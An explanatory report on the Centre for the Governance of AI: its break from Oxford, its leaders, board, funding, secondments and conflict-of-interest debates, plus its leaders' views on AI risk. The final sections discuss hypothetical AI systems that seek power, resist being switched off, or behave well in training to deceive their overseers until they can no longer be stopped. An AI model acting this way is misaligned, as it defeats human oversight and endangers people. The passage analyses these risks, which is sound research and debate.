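# The leadership of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)

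## How did GovAI become independent, and who runs it?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit think tank with its main office in London. It studies AI governance, meaning the laws, norms, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It also publishes papers, advises governments and AI companies, and trains people who want to enter the field. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it, and Ben Garfinkel has led it since 2021.

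GovAI says on its website that it is mainly interested in the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, both now and in more extreme forms later. Its researchers ask how developers should decide what to build and release, what governments should require of them, where countries need to coordinate, and who should have access to the computing power that AI runs on. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GovAI also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy.

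GovAI has two main training programmes. The Seasonal Fellowship brings in newcomers for three months to do a supervised project. Research Scholars hold a visiting post for a year, and some stay on, including GovAI's current Director of Research.

### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI's website gives its founding year as 2018, but Garfinkel wrote in his introduction to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the organisation began ten years earlier, which implies 2016.

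GovAI's start can reasonably be dated to 2018 or to around 2016, when its people began this work, because it grew out of two earlier groups. The first, the Global Politics of AI Research Group, started at Yale University in 2016 with Garfinkel among its founding members. The Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 Dafoe, by then an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI, set up the centre under its present name.

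The new centre was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. GovAI's *About Us* page from January 2019 describes FHI as a place where academics applied mathematics, philosophy and social science to "big-picture questions about humanity and its prospects". Its priorities included the gravest dangers facing humanity, such as advanced AI.

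### Leaving Oxford in 2021

GovAI became independent after Dafoe was offered a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold a dual appointment, and that the centre could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he did. Dafoe took the job, and GovAI's members chose to turn the centre into a nonprofit.

GovAI had other reasons too. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the post announcing the change, GovAI wrote that it had already considered becoming a nonprofit, mainly to have much less administration and more freedom to try new activities. It added that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. These reasons seem genuine but secondary, since the group had not acted on them before Oxford's ruling.

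In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. In his review of 2021, Garfinkel listed hiring and fundraising first among the things that had become more flexible after GovAI left Oxford. The freeze probably played a part in the decision to leave, though neither he nor the announcement mentions it.

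The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives the same date. GovAI had left more than two years earlier, so it did not lose its institutional home when FHI closed.

GovAI became independent over several months of 2021. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022), an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates independence to June 2021, which is probably nearer the start of the process than the end. Garfinkel credited Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux in particular with the work. Besides arranging the departure, they had to find a legal home for the group, redraw its management structure and build a website. GovAI also raised $3.8 million for the years ahead.

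The leadership plan changed between the announcement and the nonprofit's relaunch. At first, Dafoe was to remain as a co-leader while he worked at DeepMind. In its relaunch post, GovAI instead named Garfinkel as acting director, who led the organisation, and Dafoe as president, who advised it and worked on research projects. GovAI did not explain the change in the post. Dafoe was by then running DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team.

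By his own account, Garfinkel stepped up to lead GovAI in 2021, after five years in GovAI and its predecessor groups. It is less clear when he stopped being "acting" director. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists him as Director as of May 2024. GovAI's *Team* page still gave that title in August 2025, and he was Executive Director by early 2026. His job does not seem to have changed with the newest title, since GovAI described him both before and after as the person who sets its direction and makes its key decisions.

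### Legal independence in 2024

After 2021, GovAI was outside the university but was still not a legal entity. It operated through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that held its money and was legally responsible for it. In 2021, Garfinkel identified the sponsor as the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. GovAI's later reports call the sponsor Effective Ventures, the name the Centre's legal entity took in 2022. The sponsorship, which GovAI had called temporary, lasted about three years.

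The sponsor held GovAI's bank account and ran much of its operations, so GovAI had to hire people to take over those functions before it could leave. GovAI's operations team more than doubled in 2024.

The separation came that same year. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the organisation set up one legal entity in the United States and one in Britain, each with its own staff, activities and board. The American one, Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., has 501(c)(3) status, the usual tax exemption for a US charity. The British one is a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many nonprofits use. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)* lists its incorporation date as 7 August 2024. The American charity wholly controls the British company, so GovAI is legally an American organisation with a UK subsidiary, although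 its history is British and its main office is in London.

This is why GovAI gives two dates for its independence, as well as two for its founding. GovAI says on its website that it became an independent nonprofit in 2021, but in its latest annual report it calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization".

Until 2021, Oxford had the last word. The university could rule on Dafoe's appointment, and FHI staff needed its approval to help set up the new nonprofit. From 2021 to 2024, Garfinkel ran GovAI with an advisory board, but the sponsor was legally responsible for it and presumably had final authority too. GovAI never quite said so, but implied it by writing that, with the spin-out, it had "assumed full responsibility and control over its operations". Since the spin-out, the board of the American charity has had final authority, and Garfinkel has run GovAI under it.

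### The people in charge

Garfinkel studied physics as well as mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then took a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. His thesis, according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*, was on how economic growth promotes international security. He has also researched AI and security, the causes of war, and the difficulty of forecasting risks from new technology. Before he took over GovAI, he headed the AI governance team at FHI. The Oxford Martin School's *Ben Garfinkel* also lists him as a postdoctoral researcher, so he still has a tie to the university GovAI left.

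Dafoe no longer helps run GovAI, which lists him as an affiliate. At DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, he moved from the strategy team to become Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, a title he held in May 2024 and still held in August 2025. GovAI's *Team* page of November 2026 lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance.

For most of the period since 2021, Anderljung was the second most prominent person in GovAI's research. He had been a consultant at EY Sweden, and was GovAI's deputy director for a time. He was Head of Policy when GovAI relaunched. In 2022 he went on secondment to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports Britain's prime minister, as a senior policy specialist. He returned to lead GovAI's policy team, and in 2024 his role expanded to cover all of its research, with the title Director of Policy and Research.

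He no longer has that title. By November 2026 GovAI listed him as Principal Researcher, and John Halstead as Director of Research. Halstead has a doctorate in political philosophy from Oxford and had worked at the Forethought Foundation and at Founders Pledge, as well as for a television company. His rise within GovAI was quick:

- Research Scholar in May 2024, working on the misuse of AI and on cost-benefit analysis in AI policy
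- Research Fellow by August 2025
- head of the threat modelling team by early 2026, in succession to Luca Righetti (threat modelling means working out in detail how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, such as an attack on an electricity grid)
- Director of Research by November 2026

It is unclear exactly when or why the two men's titles changed. GovAI's annual report for 2025, written in early 2026, still lists Anderljung in his old post, as does the April 2026 version of his GovAI staff profile, *Markus Anderljung*. But the profile is weak evidence for the date because it may not have been updated. It also describes him as "currently" drafting a European code of practice, work that the annual report had already put in the past tense. The change became public between early 2026 and November. It looks like a move out of management, because the team page now lists Anderljung first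 among the researchers, after the five people with organisation-wide posts. The page doesn't indicate whether he asked to move.

At its relaunch, GovAI advertised for a chief of staff who would report only to the director and take over many of his duties. Georg Arndt, a former project manager at FHI and economic consultant, has that role and manages the staff who are not researchers. Valerie Belu joined in early 2024 to organise the fellowships, became head of talent development a year later, and became Director of Talent in June 2025. Operations has had more turnover. Ryan Fugate ran it through the spin-out, and Abraham Rowe succeeded him in June 2025. By November 2026, Rowe was no longer on the team page and Katherine Gilmore was Head of Operations.

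### The board

GovAI's first board, in 2021, had only an advisory role. Its five members were Dafoe; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Toby Ord, a philosopher and colleague from FHI; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. McCauley and Toner were also on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days.

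When GovAI spun out, this group became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Cotra left it. GovAI thanked both for steering it through its first three years outside Oxford but did not say why they left. It then vetted dozens of candidates, and the board invited two to join.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how new technologies shift power between states. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge and was the first executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Although the search was wide, both already had ties to GovAI. Ding had been an affiliate since at least the relaunch and had published with Dafoe in 2021, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-authored a GovAI report on the open release of powerful models.

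Ord has since left the board as well. The annual report for 2025 lists him as a director, but the team page of November 2026 does not. The four remaining directors are Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner. Like the change in research director, his departure happened sometime in 2026, and the reason is unclear. It could also affect the British subsidiary, because in early 2026 Ord was the only one of its three board members from outside GovAI's staff. The other two were Anderljung and the operations manager, Paul Harding.

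### Money, staff and offices

GovAI's spending tripled in two years. The figures below come from its own annual reports. By early 2026 it had completed one audit, which covered its 2024 accounts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Seasonal Fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
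| UK office | Oxford | Oxford | London from April |

The staff figures include people in visiting posts such as Research Scholars. The number of fellows in 2025 is uncertain because Garfinkel's introduction to the same report gives a different figure, 74.

Spending nearly doubled in 2025, while the staff grew by a third. Staff costs took about 60 per cent of the budget in both years, so they rose from roughly $3.6 million to $7.1 million. They include the fellows, whose number more than doubled. Most of the remaining increase was in facilities and equipment, which went from about a tenth of spending (some $0.6 million) to about a fifth ($2.4 million). Part of that was the one-off cost of fitting out a new office.

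GovAI stayed in Oxford for years after it became independent, at first in the same building as FHI. In April 2025 it moved to King's Cross in central London. It said the move would give it more people to hire from, put it near policymakers, and bring it into closer contact with other organisations in the field. It also expected the larger office and operations team to support up to 30 more staff over the following years.

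GovAI then expanded to the United States, holding its first Washington fellowship in October 2025. In early 2026 it was setting up an office there for later fellows and a growing group of permanent researchers. It planned to host around 100 fellows across the two cities that year and to enlarge its research team by another 25 to 50 per cent, after growing it from 11 to 17 people in 2025. In November 2026 its team page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and the board, though some may not be full-time employees.

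## How close is GovAI to AI companies, governments and its funders?

### The DeepMind objection

An early public dispute about GovAI's independence arose in the comments on its 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post announcing that it was becoming a nonprofit. The plan then was for Dafoe to co-lead GovAI while working at DeepMind. A commenter argued that this would give him a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, on AI regulation, because such regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind.

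The commenter had also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, but withdrew this in January 2022. The withdrawal doesn't affect the objection, which requires only that Alphabet had money at stake in regulation and that Dafoe worked for an Alphabet company.

A member of GovAI's team replied that GovAI did need to manage such conflicts but had not yet decided how. It would probably ask anyone with a clear conflict to stay out of the relevant decision, for instance if it ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. It also wanted a board with no majority from industry, academia or the policy world. The team member added that GovAI's policy work had been cautious so far and had seldom taken a side on whether there should be more or less regulation. That is weak reassurance, because a conflict of interest might itself lead a group to stay neutral.

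GovAI wrote up its rules when it relaunched. In the version on its website in May 2026, GovAI still described Effective Ventures as its fiscal sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisory board, though both arrangements had ended in 2024. Effective Ventures took that name in 2022, so the text probably dates from between 2022 and 2024. GovAI does not seem to have published a newer version.

Under these rules, GovAI asks staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision, and those with a strong conflict to keep their opinions to themselves as well. GovAI does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations, and it will refuse any donation that it thinks might compromise its independence or accuracy. It kept the word "currently" although the forum commenter had wanted a lasting ban on company money, arguing that even the hope of a future donation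 could influence a think tank.

GovAI did not make its aim of a balanced board a firm rule. It promised only that its advisers would come from academia, industry, philanthropy and policy. The present board still comes close to the original aim. Two of its four directors are academics, one is an entrepreneur, and Toner runs a policy research centre, although that centre is part of Georgetown University.

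Recusal works for separate decisions, such as whom to hire or whether to publish a ranking. It does much less to address the second half of the objection, that GovAI might avoid doing certain things, because nobody can withdraw from a decision about a paper that no one proposed. A researcher who hopes to work at DeepMind in two years may also see nothing to declare today. Dafoe's conflict matters less than it did, since he left the board in 2024 and is now only an affiliate.

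### Who pays for GovAI

GovAI's largest donor has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 it had given nearly $3 million, according to the EA Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000.

In its May 2024 report, GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years, with room for growth. Coefficient Giving probably still supplied most of GovAI's funding in 2025, but its present share is uncertain because GovAI's spending has tripled since 2023, and GovAI lists its main donors each year without saying how much each gave.

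Longview Philanthropy gave to GovAI in 2024 and 2025. Its AI programme director, Michael Aird, is a GovAI affiliate. Other donors since 2023 include the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and several anonymous individuals. GovAI has said repeatedly that it wants to depend less on a few large donors. It planned to hire a fundraiser in 2024 and again in 2025, but in November 2026 its team page listed nobody with that job title.

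GovAI refuses company donations but still has an indirect financial link with AI companies through Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the OpenAI grant supported safety work and came with no stake in the company.

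Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was also on GovAI's advisory board until 2024, while her employer was providing most of GovAI's funding. Donation rules don't cover this more direct connection between GovAI and its funder.

### Where its people have gone

Several people who helped build GovAI now work at AI companies, in government or at RAND, a large American think tank. Most of the job titles below come from GovAI rather than the employers, so some may be out of date.

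| | At GovAI | Moved to | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director | DeepMind, 2021 | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, Google DeepMind (November 2026) |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder and early leader | OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and adviser to the Prime Minister (November 2026) |
| Toby Shevlane | Researcher | DeepMind | Co-founder and chief executive of Mantic, an AI forecasting company (November 2026) |
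| Anne le Roux | Head of Partnerships | Anthropic, early 2023 | Chief of staff to Anthropic's president (2023) |
| Emma Bluemke | Research Manager | Anthropic, by May 2024 | Building new programmes at Anthropic (2024) |
| Lennart Heim | Staff researcher | RAND, by May 2024 | Associate information scientist at RAND and professor at its graduate school (November 2026) |

Leung has had the most senior government career of the six. She was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she became chief technology officer of the new UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* reported that she then also began advising Keir Starmer, dividing her time between Downing Street and the institute.

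GovAI likes to advertise Heim's career path. He arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then joined the staff. Within two years, GovAI says, policymakers were regularly asking for his advice on regulating AI through the computing power it needs.

People who leave GovAI often keep a formal affiliation with it. In November 2026 GovAI listed 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows. Four of them worked at Google DeepMind, and none worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

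GovAI also lends staff to governments. In 2022 Anderljung and his colleague Jonas Freund (then Jonas Schuett) spent a few months working on AI regulation in the Cabinet Office's Brexit Opportunities Unit. In 2023 GovAI seconded people to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was setting up what became the AI Security Institute while Britain prepared to host the first global summit on AI safety. The government broke up DSIT in 2026.

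More secondments followed in 2024 and 2025, some to the institute itself. GovAI also placed two people in the foresight unit of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It is unclear who paid the seconded staff.

The person who became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025 declared in a DSIT register that a family member was a GovAI Research Scholar and had recently been on secondment to the department.

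### What the fellowship figures show

The number of Seasonal Fellows more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, but applications grew much faster, from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. There were about 28 applicants for each place in 2023 and over 200 in 2025.

About 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, according to GovAI. The rest are mostly in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including other work on AI safety. In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent thought the programme had sped up their career by a year and raised their impact in the field by 50 per cent.

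Neither result shows what effect the fellowship had. GovAI chose its fellows from a large pool because they looked promising, and many of them would have found jobs in AI governance anyway, particularly while governments and companies were hiring. The survey did ask about the programme's effect, but fellows cannot know what careers they would have had without it. They also have some reason to think well of a three-month programme they competed hard to enter, and those who did well may have been more likely to respond. "Impact" also has no unit, so it is hard to say what a 50 per cent increase would mean.

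GovAI could run a better test by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place in the last round, looking at what both groups were doing a year later. It already has the data on fellows, because it built its first full database of alumni careers in 2025.

The programme gives GovAI a wide network. Its alumni have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in the US Senate and the Department of War, and at the EU AI Office. Others have gone to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and to the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the AI industry. Without numbers for each destination, it is impossible to tell whether companies or governments gain more from the programme.

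### Advice to companies

GovAI advises AI companies on their safety frameworks. These are published policies in which a company sets out which AI risks it will not accept and how it will avoid them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, many leading developers promised to write one. GovAI gave some of them feedback on their frameworks that year and continued the work in 2025. In November 2024, it held a conference with the UK AI Security Institute, where 100 people from AI companies, universities and civil society discussed how to write and implement the frameworks.

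GovAI's annual reports do not name the companies that received feedback, so outsiders cannot tell what GovAI asked them to change or whether they did. Google DeepMind has a safety framework, and Dafoe was DeepMind's Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at the time. If DeepMind was among the companies, GovAI's staff were probably commenting on work their founder was partly responsible for. Probably no company paid for the advice, since GovAI describes its funders as philanthropic organisations and individuals.

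GovAI's published research on the frameworks is somewhat critical of the industry. Its researchers drew up a rubric for grading the frameworks and worked out how outside reviewers could check whether companies follow them. They also raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model.

### The criticism, and what would count as bias

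Since 2023, journalists and campaigners have criticised the ties between AI policy, wealthy donors and AI companies. Most of this criticism is about other organisations, but much of it could apply to GovAI.

Politico's October 2023 article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows. The three senators leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

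Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that they need not hold any particular worldview.

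Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a newsletter for Fortune, took the Politico report as evidence that Silicon Valley was trying to sway officials from the inside. By Lazzaro's figures, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the US government in 2022, over twenty times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first fellows. But a fellow inside a senator's office may well have more influence than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting.

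There were similar complaints in Britain. In *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens attacked the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team inside DSIT that became the AI Security Institute, over its members' links with AI companies and effective altruism. The group also asked why the government had not picked experts with a different outlook. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* later reported that two other institutes and a technology company had placed staff in DSIT, which led to fears that the government was outsourcing AI policy. GovAI's secondments to DSIT raise the same concern.

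Some critics think donors' money has tilted the whole debate. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that attention to existential danger would steer lawmakers away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly complains that in 2023, worries about human survival often crowded out attention to the harms of corporate control over AI. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, so its criticism in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is harder to dismiss as indifference to the future. It thinks longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources, partly because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

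This seems to me the wrong place to look for corruption, but a good place to look for imbalance.

Donors who worry about catastrophic AI risks tend to fund researchers who already share that worry. Even if all of those researchers are honest and competent, policymakers will hear more from them than from people whose concerns attract less money. This describes GovAI better than the charge of a conflict of interest does, although GovAI has also built up research on jobs and the economy.

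Raji also argued that licensing would entrench the biggest companies, since few others could meet the requirements. This is relevant to GovAI because its researchers discussed licensing as an option in 2023. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources and so help smaller ones. Both can be partly right. Start-ups that build modest systems would be exempt, but those trying to compete at the frontier would face a new cost that established rivals could more easily afford.

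The case for these arrangements is that governments need the expertise. Politico found that both critics and supporters attribute the network's growth to Washington's shortage of staff who understand technology. Zwetsloot said that governments should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. Garfinkel, who has an obvious interest in the matter, makes the same case for GovAI's training programmes. The argument is sound, because officials who cannot get advice from think tanks will probably get more of it from the companies they are supposed to regulate. But it supports training people more strongly than it supports letting donors pay them while they work in government.

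The moves, secondments and private feedback are strong evidence that GovAI has access to decision-makers, and that companies and donors have access to GovAI. Showing bias would take different evidence, such as a conclusion that changed after a donor objected, or a habit of treating DeepMind more gently than its rivals. None of these critics offers such evidence about GovAI, and its work on safety frameworks is weak evidence against bias. But such bias would be hard to spot from outside while GovAI's advice to companies stays private.

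David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that where fellows come from should be fully disclosed. GovAI could apply that principle to itself by naming the companies it advises, publishing how much each large donor gives, and replacing a conflict-of-interest policy that still lists Dafoe as chair of GovAI's board.

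## How serious do Dafoe and Garfinkel think the risks of AI are?

Dafoe and Garfinkel have both built careers on the view that AI could go catastrophically wrong, but they focus on different risks. Dafoe has written mostly about competition between companies and between states. Garfinkel is better known for criticising the argument that an AI system might act against its makers. In a review from around 2021, he put the chance of one such catastrophe by 2070 at 0.4 per cent.

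### Dafoe on competition

People often sort the dangers of a technology into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and competition rather than from any one accident or malicious user.

Suppose two AI companies each want three more months to test a new model, but each expects its rival to release in one month and thinks the rival is less careful. Releasing early then looks responsible to both, because it keeps a less careful company from taking the market. The public gets two poorly tested models that neither company wanted to release, even though nobody misused anything and no engineer made a mistake. Better engineering at one company would not have solved this, but a rule that bound both might have.

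Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) already listed an AI race that sacrifices safety among the gravest risks, along with lost jobs, stronger totalitarian states and instability between great powers. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), he argued that people who care about the long-term future should imagine a world full of competing AI systems, and AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, as well as a single superintelligent machine. In a world of competing systems, competition could slowly erode things people value even if no system rebelled.

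Dafoe discussed competition again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He argued that societies can seldom refuse a powerful technology for long, because rivals that adopt it overtake them, but that people can still influence how it develops. This is a convenient view for someone at Google DeepMind, though he was writing about technology and military competition before he worked there.

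The idea of structural risk is most useful for choosing remedies and less useful for judging how big the danger is, because some rivalry contributes to almost any bad outcome.

### Garfinkel on war and lock-in

Garfinkel was working in Dafoe's Oxford group when he gave a sceptical talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, at an effective altruism conference in London (Garfinkel 2018). He granted that AI would probably transform the world, but denied that this alone made it a good thing to work on. He argued that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done very little that would foreseeably help people today. He said that what matters is leverage, meaning that the outcome could go either way and will then last.

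Garfinkel applied this test to risks similar to those that concern Dafoe. AI might make war between great powers more likely, for instance by shifting power between them or by favouring attack over defence. Garfinkel found this plausible and badly under-researched, but said that nobody yet knew how worried to be. He added that even a mid-sized war might not affect the very long run, a thought he called somewhat callous.

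He was more doubtful that early decisions about AI would become permanent. Apart from the major religions, he could think of few human choices that had lasted for many centuries, and fewer whose results anyone could have predicted.

### The classic case for catastrophe

The third danger in the talk was accidents, and there the main text was *Superintelligence* (2014) by FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book and Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essays support an argument with roughly these steps:

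1. One AI system becomes far more capable than any person or any other system, within a short time.
2. Ability and goals develop separately, so the system can be brilliant and still have a goal that its designers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so the system will try to gain power and to avoid being switched off.
4. People cannot stop it, because it is so much more capable than they are.

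In the usual example, a factory owner tells such a system to maximise paperclip production. The system then takes over the world's resources and turns them into paperclips.

Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect the sudden jump, and he referred his audience to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, two researchers who had questioned it. This step matters a great deal because gradual progress would give people a chance to see weaker systems misbehave and correct them. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a discussion of his 2020 interview on the same arguments, Garfinkel credited a 2018 post by Christiano with changing many minds. He saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s, which suggests the argument had long gone without proper scrutiny.

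He thought the paperclip story had the order of goals and capability backwards. In the story, a factory owner receives a finished superintelligence and then gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually give feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it learns from that feedback. He also disputed the story's assumption that human wishes are too subtle to convey to a machine, because people had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify exactly either.

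Garfinkel was also uneasy about how thin the literature was. It had received little careful criticism, and many AI researchers who encountered a summary of the argument found it implausible. One sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, agreed that the field had no good critics and said this was because sceptics in machine learning thought the case too obviously wrong to be worth their time.

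Even so, Garfinkel called himself fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as fields to work in. He said that no other way of improving the distant future offered certainty either, and he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with very long-term effects in mind. But he warned against "justification drift", in which a community stays equally interested in AI while its reasons for that interest keep changing.

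### What the 0.4 per cent means

Garfinkel gave his most detailed opinion in an undated review of a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* contains Garfinkel's answers and Carlsmith's replies.

Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. These systems also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. Carlsmith described the route to catastrophe in six claims, each conditional on those before it.

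| Claim, by 2070 | Garfinkel | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 30% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that avoid misaligned power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that do not but still look attractive to use | 15% | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage or something comparable | 50% | 65% |
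| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% |
| All six together | 0.4% | about 5% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces how good civilisation's future could be. The 0.4 per cent covers only cases in which all six claims come true by 2070, and leaves out war, deliberate misuse and anything after that date. Carlsmith said he would raise his own total to allow for power-seeking that did not fit the six claims. A year later he increased it to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

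The two men's totals differ by a factor of nearly 13. They disagree most about the third claim, which Garfinkel named as the most important, and next most about the first. Together, these two disagreements account for a factor of almost six.

He accepted that power would help with most possible goals, but doubted whether we can infer much from this about the systems people will actually train. For example, a toy car might first have to choose whether to turn on its engine. Nearly every place it could go requires the engine, so turning it on is useful for nearly every goal. But if a trainer always gives negative feedback for starting the engine, the car will soon learn to leave it off. Adding more possible speeds would make the engine useful for even more goals without making this training harder.

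Similarly, a system might learn never to hurt anyone and still walk through a fire exit it should have avoided. It would be misaligned, meaning it pursued something its developers did not intend, but it would not be seeking power. He thought people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour for a long time to turn an assistant into a system that tries to take over. He left open whether making a useful AI that does not kill everyone is hard, like making a plane that does not crash, or easy, like making "a pair of pants that is very unlikely to explode".

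Garfinkel told an employee of Open Philanthropy, one of GovAI's main funders, that the employee had overstated the risk more than tenfold. This is some evidence that funders don't dictate the views of GovAI's leaders, although Open Philanthropy had asked for criticism.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith's best reply was that trainers may reward good behaviour that a system produces for bad reasons. A system trained to do science might come to want knowledge whatever the harm, realise that people would stop it if they knew, and behave well until they could no longer stop it. Its training record would look excellent. Carlsmith admitted that this was a rather specific story, and said he would feel much better if he knew that such deception would never happen.

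He also doubted that people could simply train away power-seeking. A system that has learned not to kill may find some other way to remove a person, such as freezing them. Developers also cannot punish everything that increases a system's power, because they will want it to do some of those things, such as learning new information.

Garfinkel objected that talk of "objectives" makes every planner sound like a fanatic, even though a couch potato makes plans without wanting to rule the world. Carlsmith answered that the hard part is building a couch potato who is also better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, and that even an ordinary one would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. But he agreed that some brilliant scientists are quite unambitious, and that it might be possible to make a system better at science without making it seek power.

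Other critics thought Carlsmith was too optimistic. Soares called his estimate of 5 per cent much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

The argument about deception seems stronger than Garfinkel's answer to it. His toy car cannot plan, and he conceded that a system that can plan might be different, because it could work out a dangerous strategy internally, where nobody would see the failed attempts. He doubted that planning would emerge by itself in simple networks, and said the most relevant evidence would be models that did dramatically better with more time to think. Developers now have such models, called reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

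### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Garfinkel's estimate of 30 per cent for the first claim now looks far too low. If it were 100 per cent and his other figures stayed the same, his total would be about 1.4 per cent. If he also adopted Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the third claim, the total would be 3.6 per cent. It therefore matters whether his doubts about alignment still hold, and recent incidents are directly relevant to that question.

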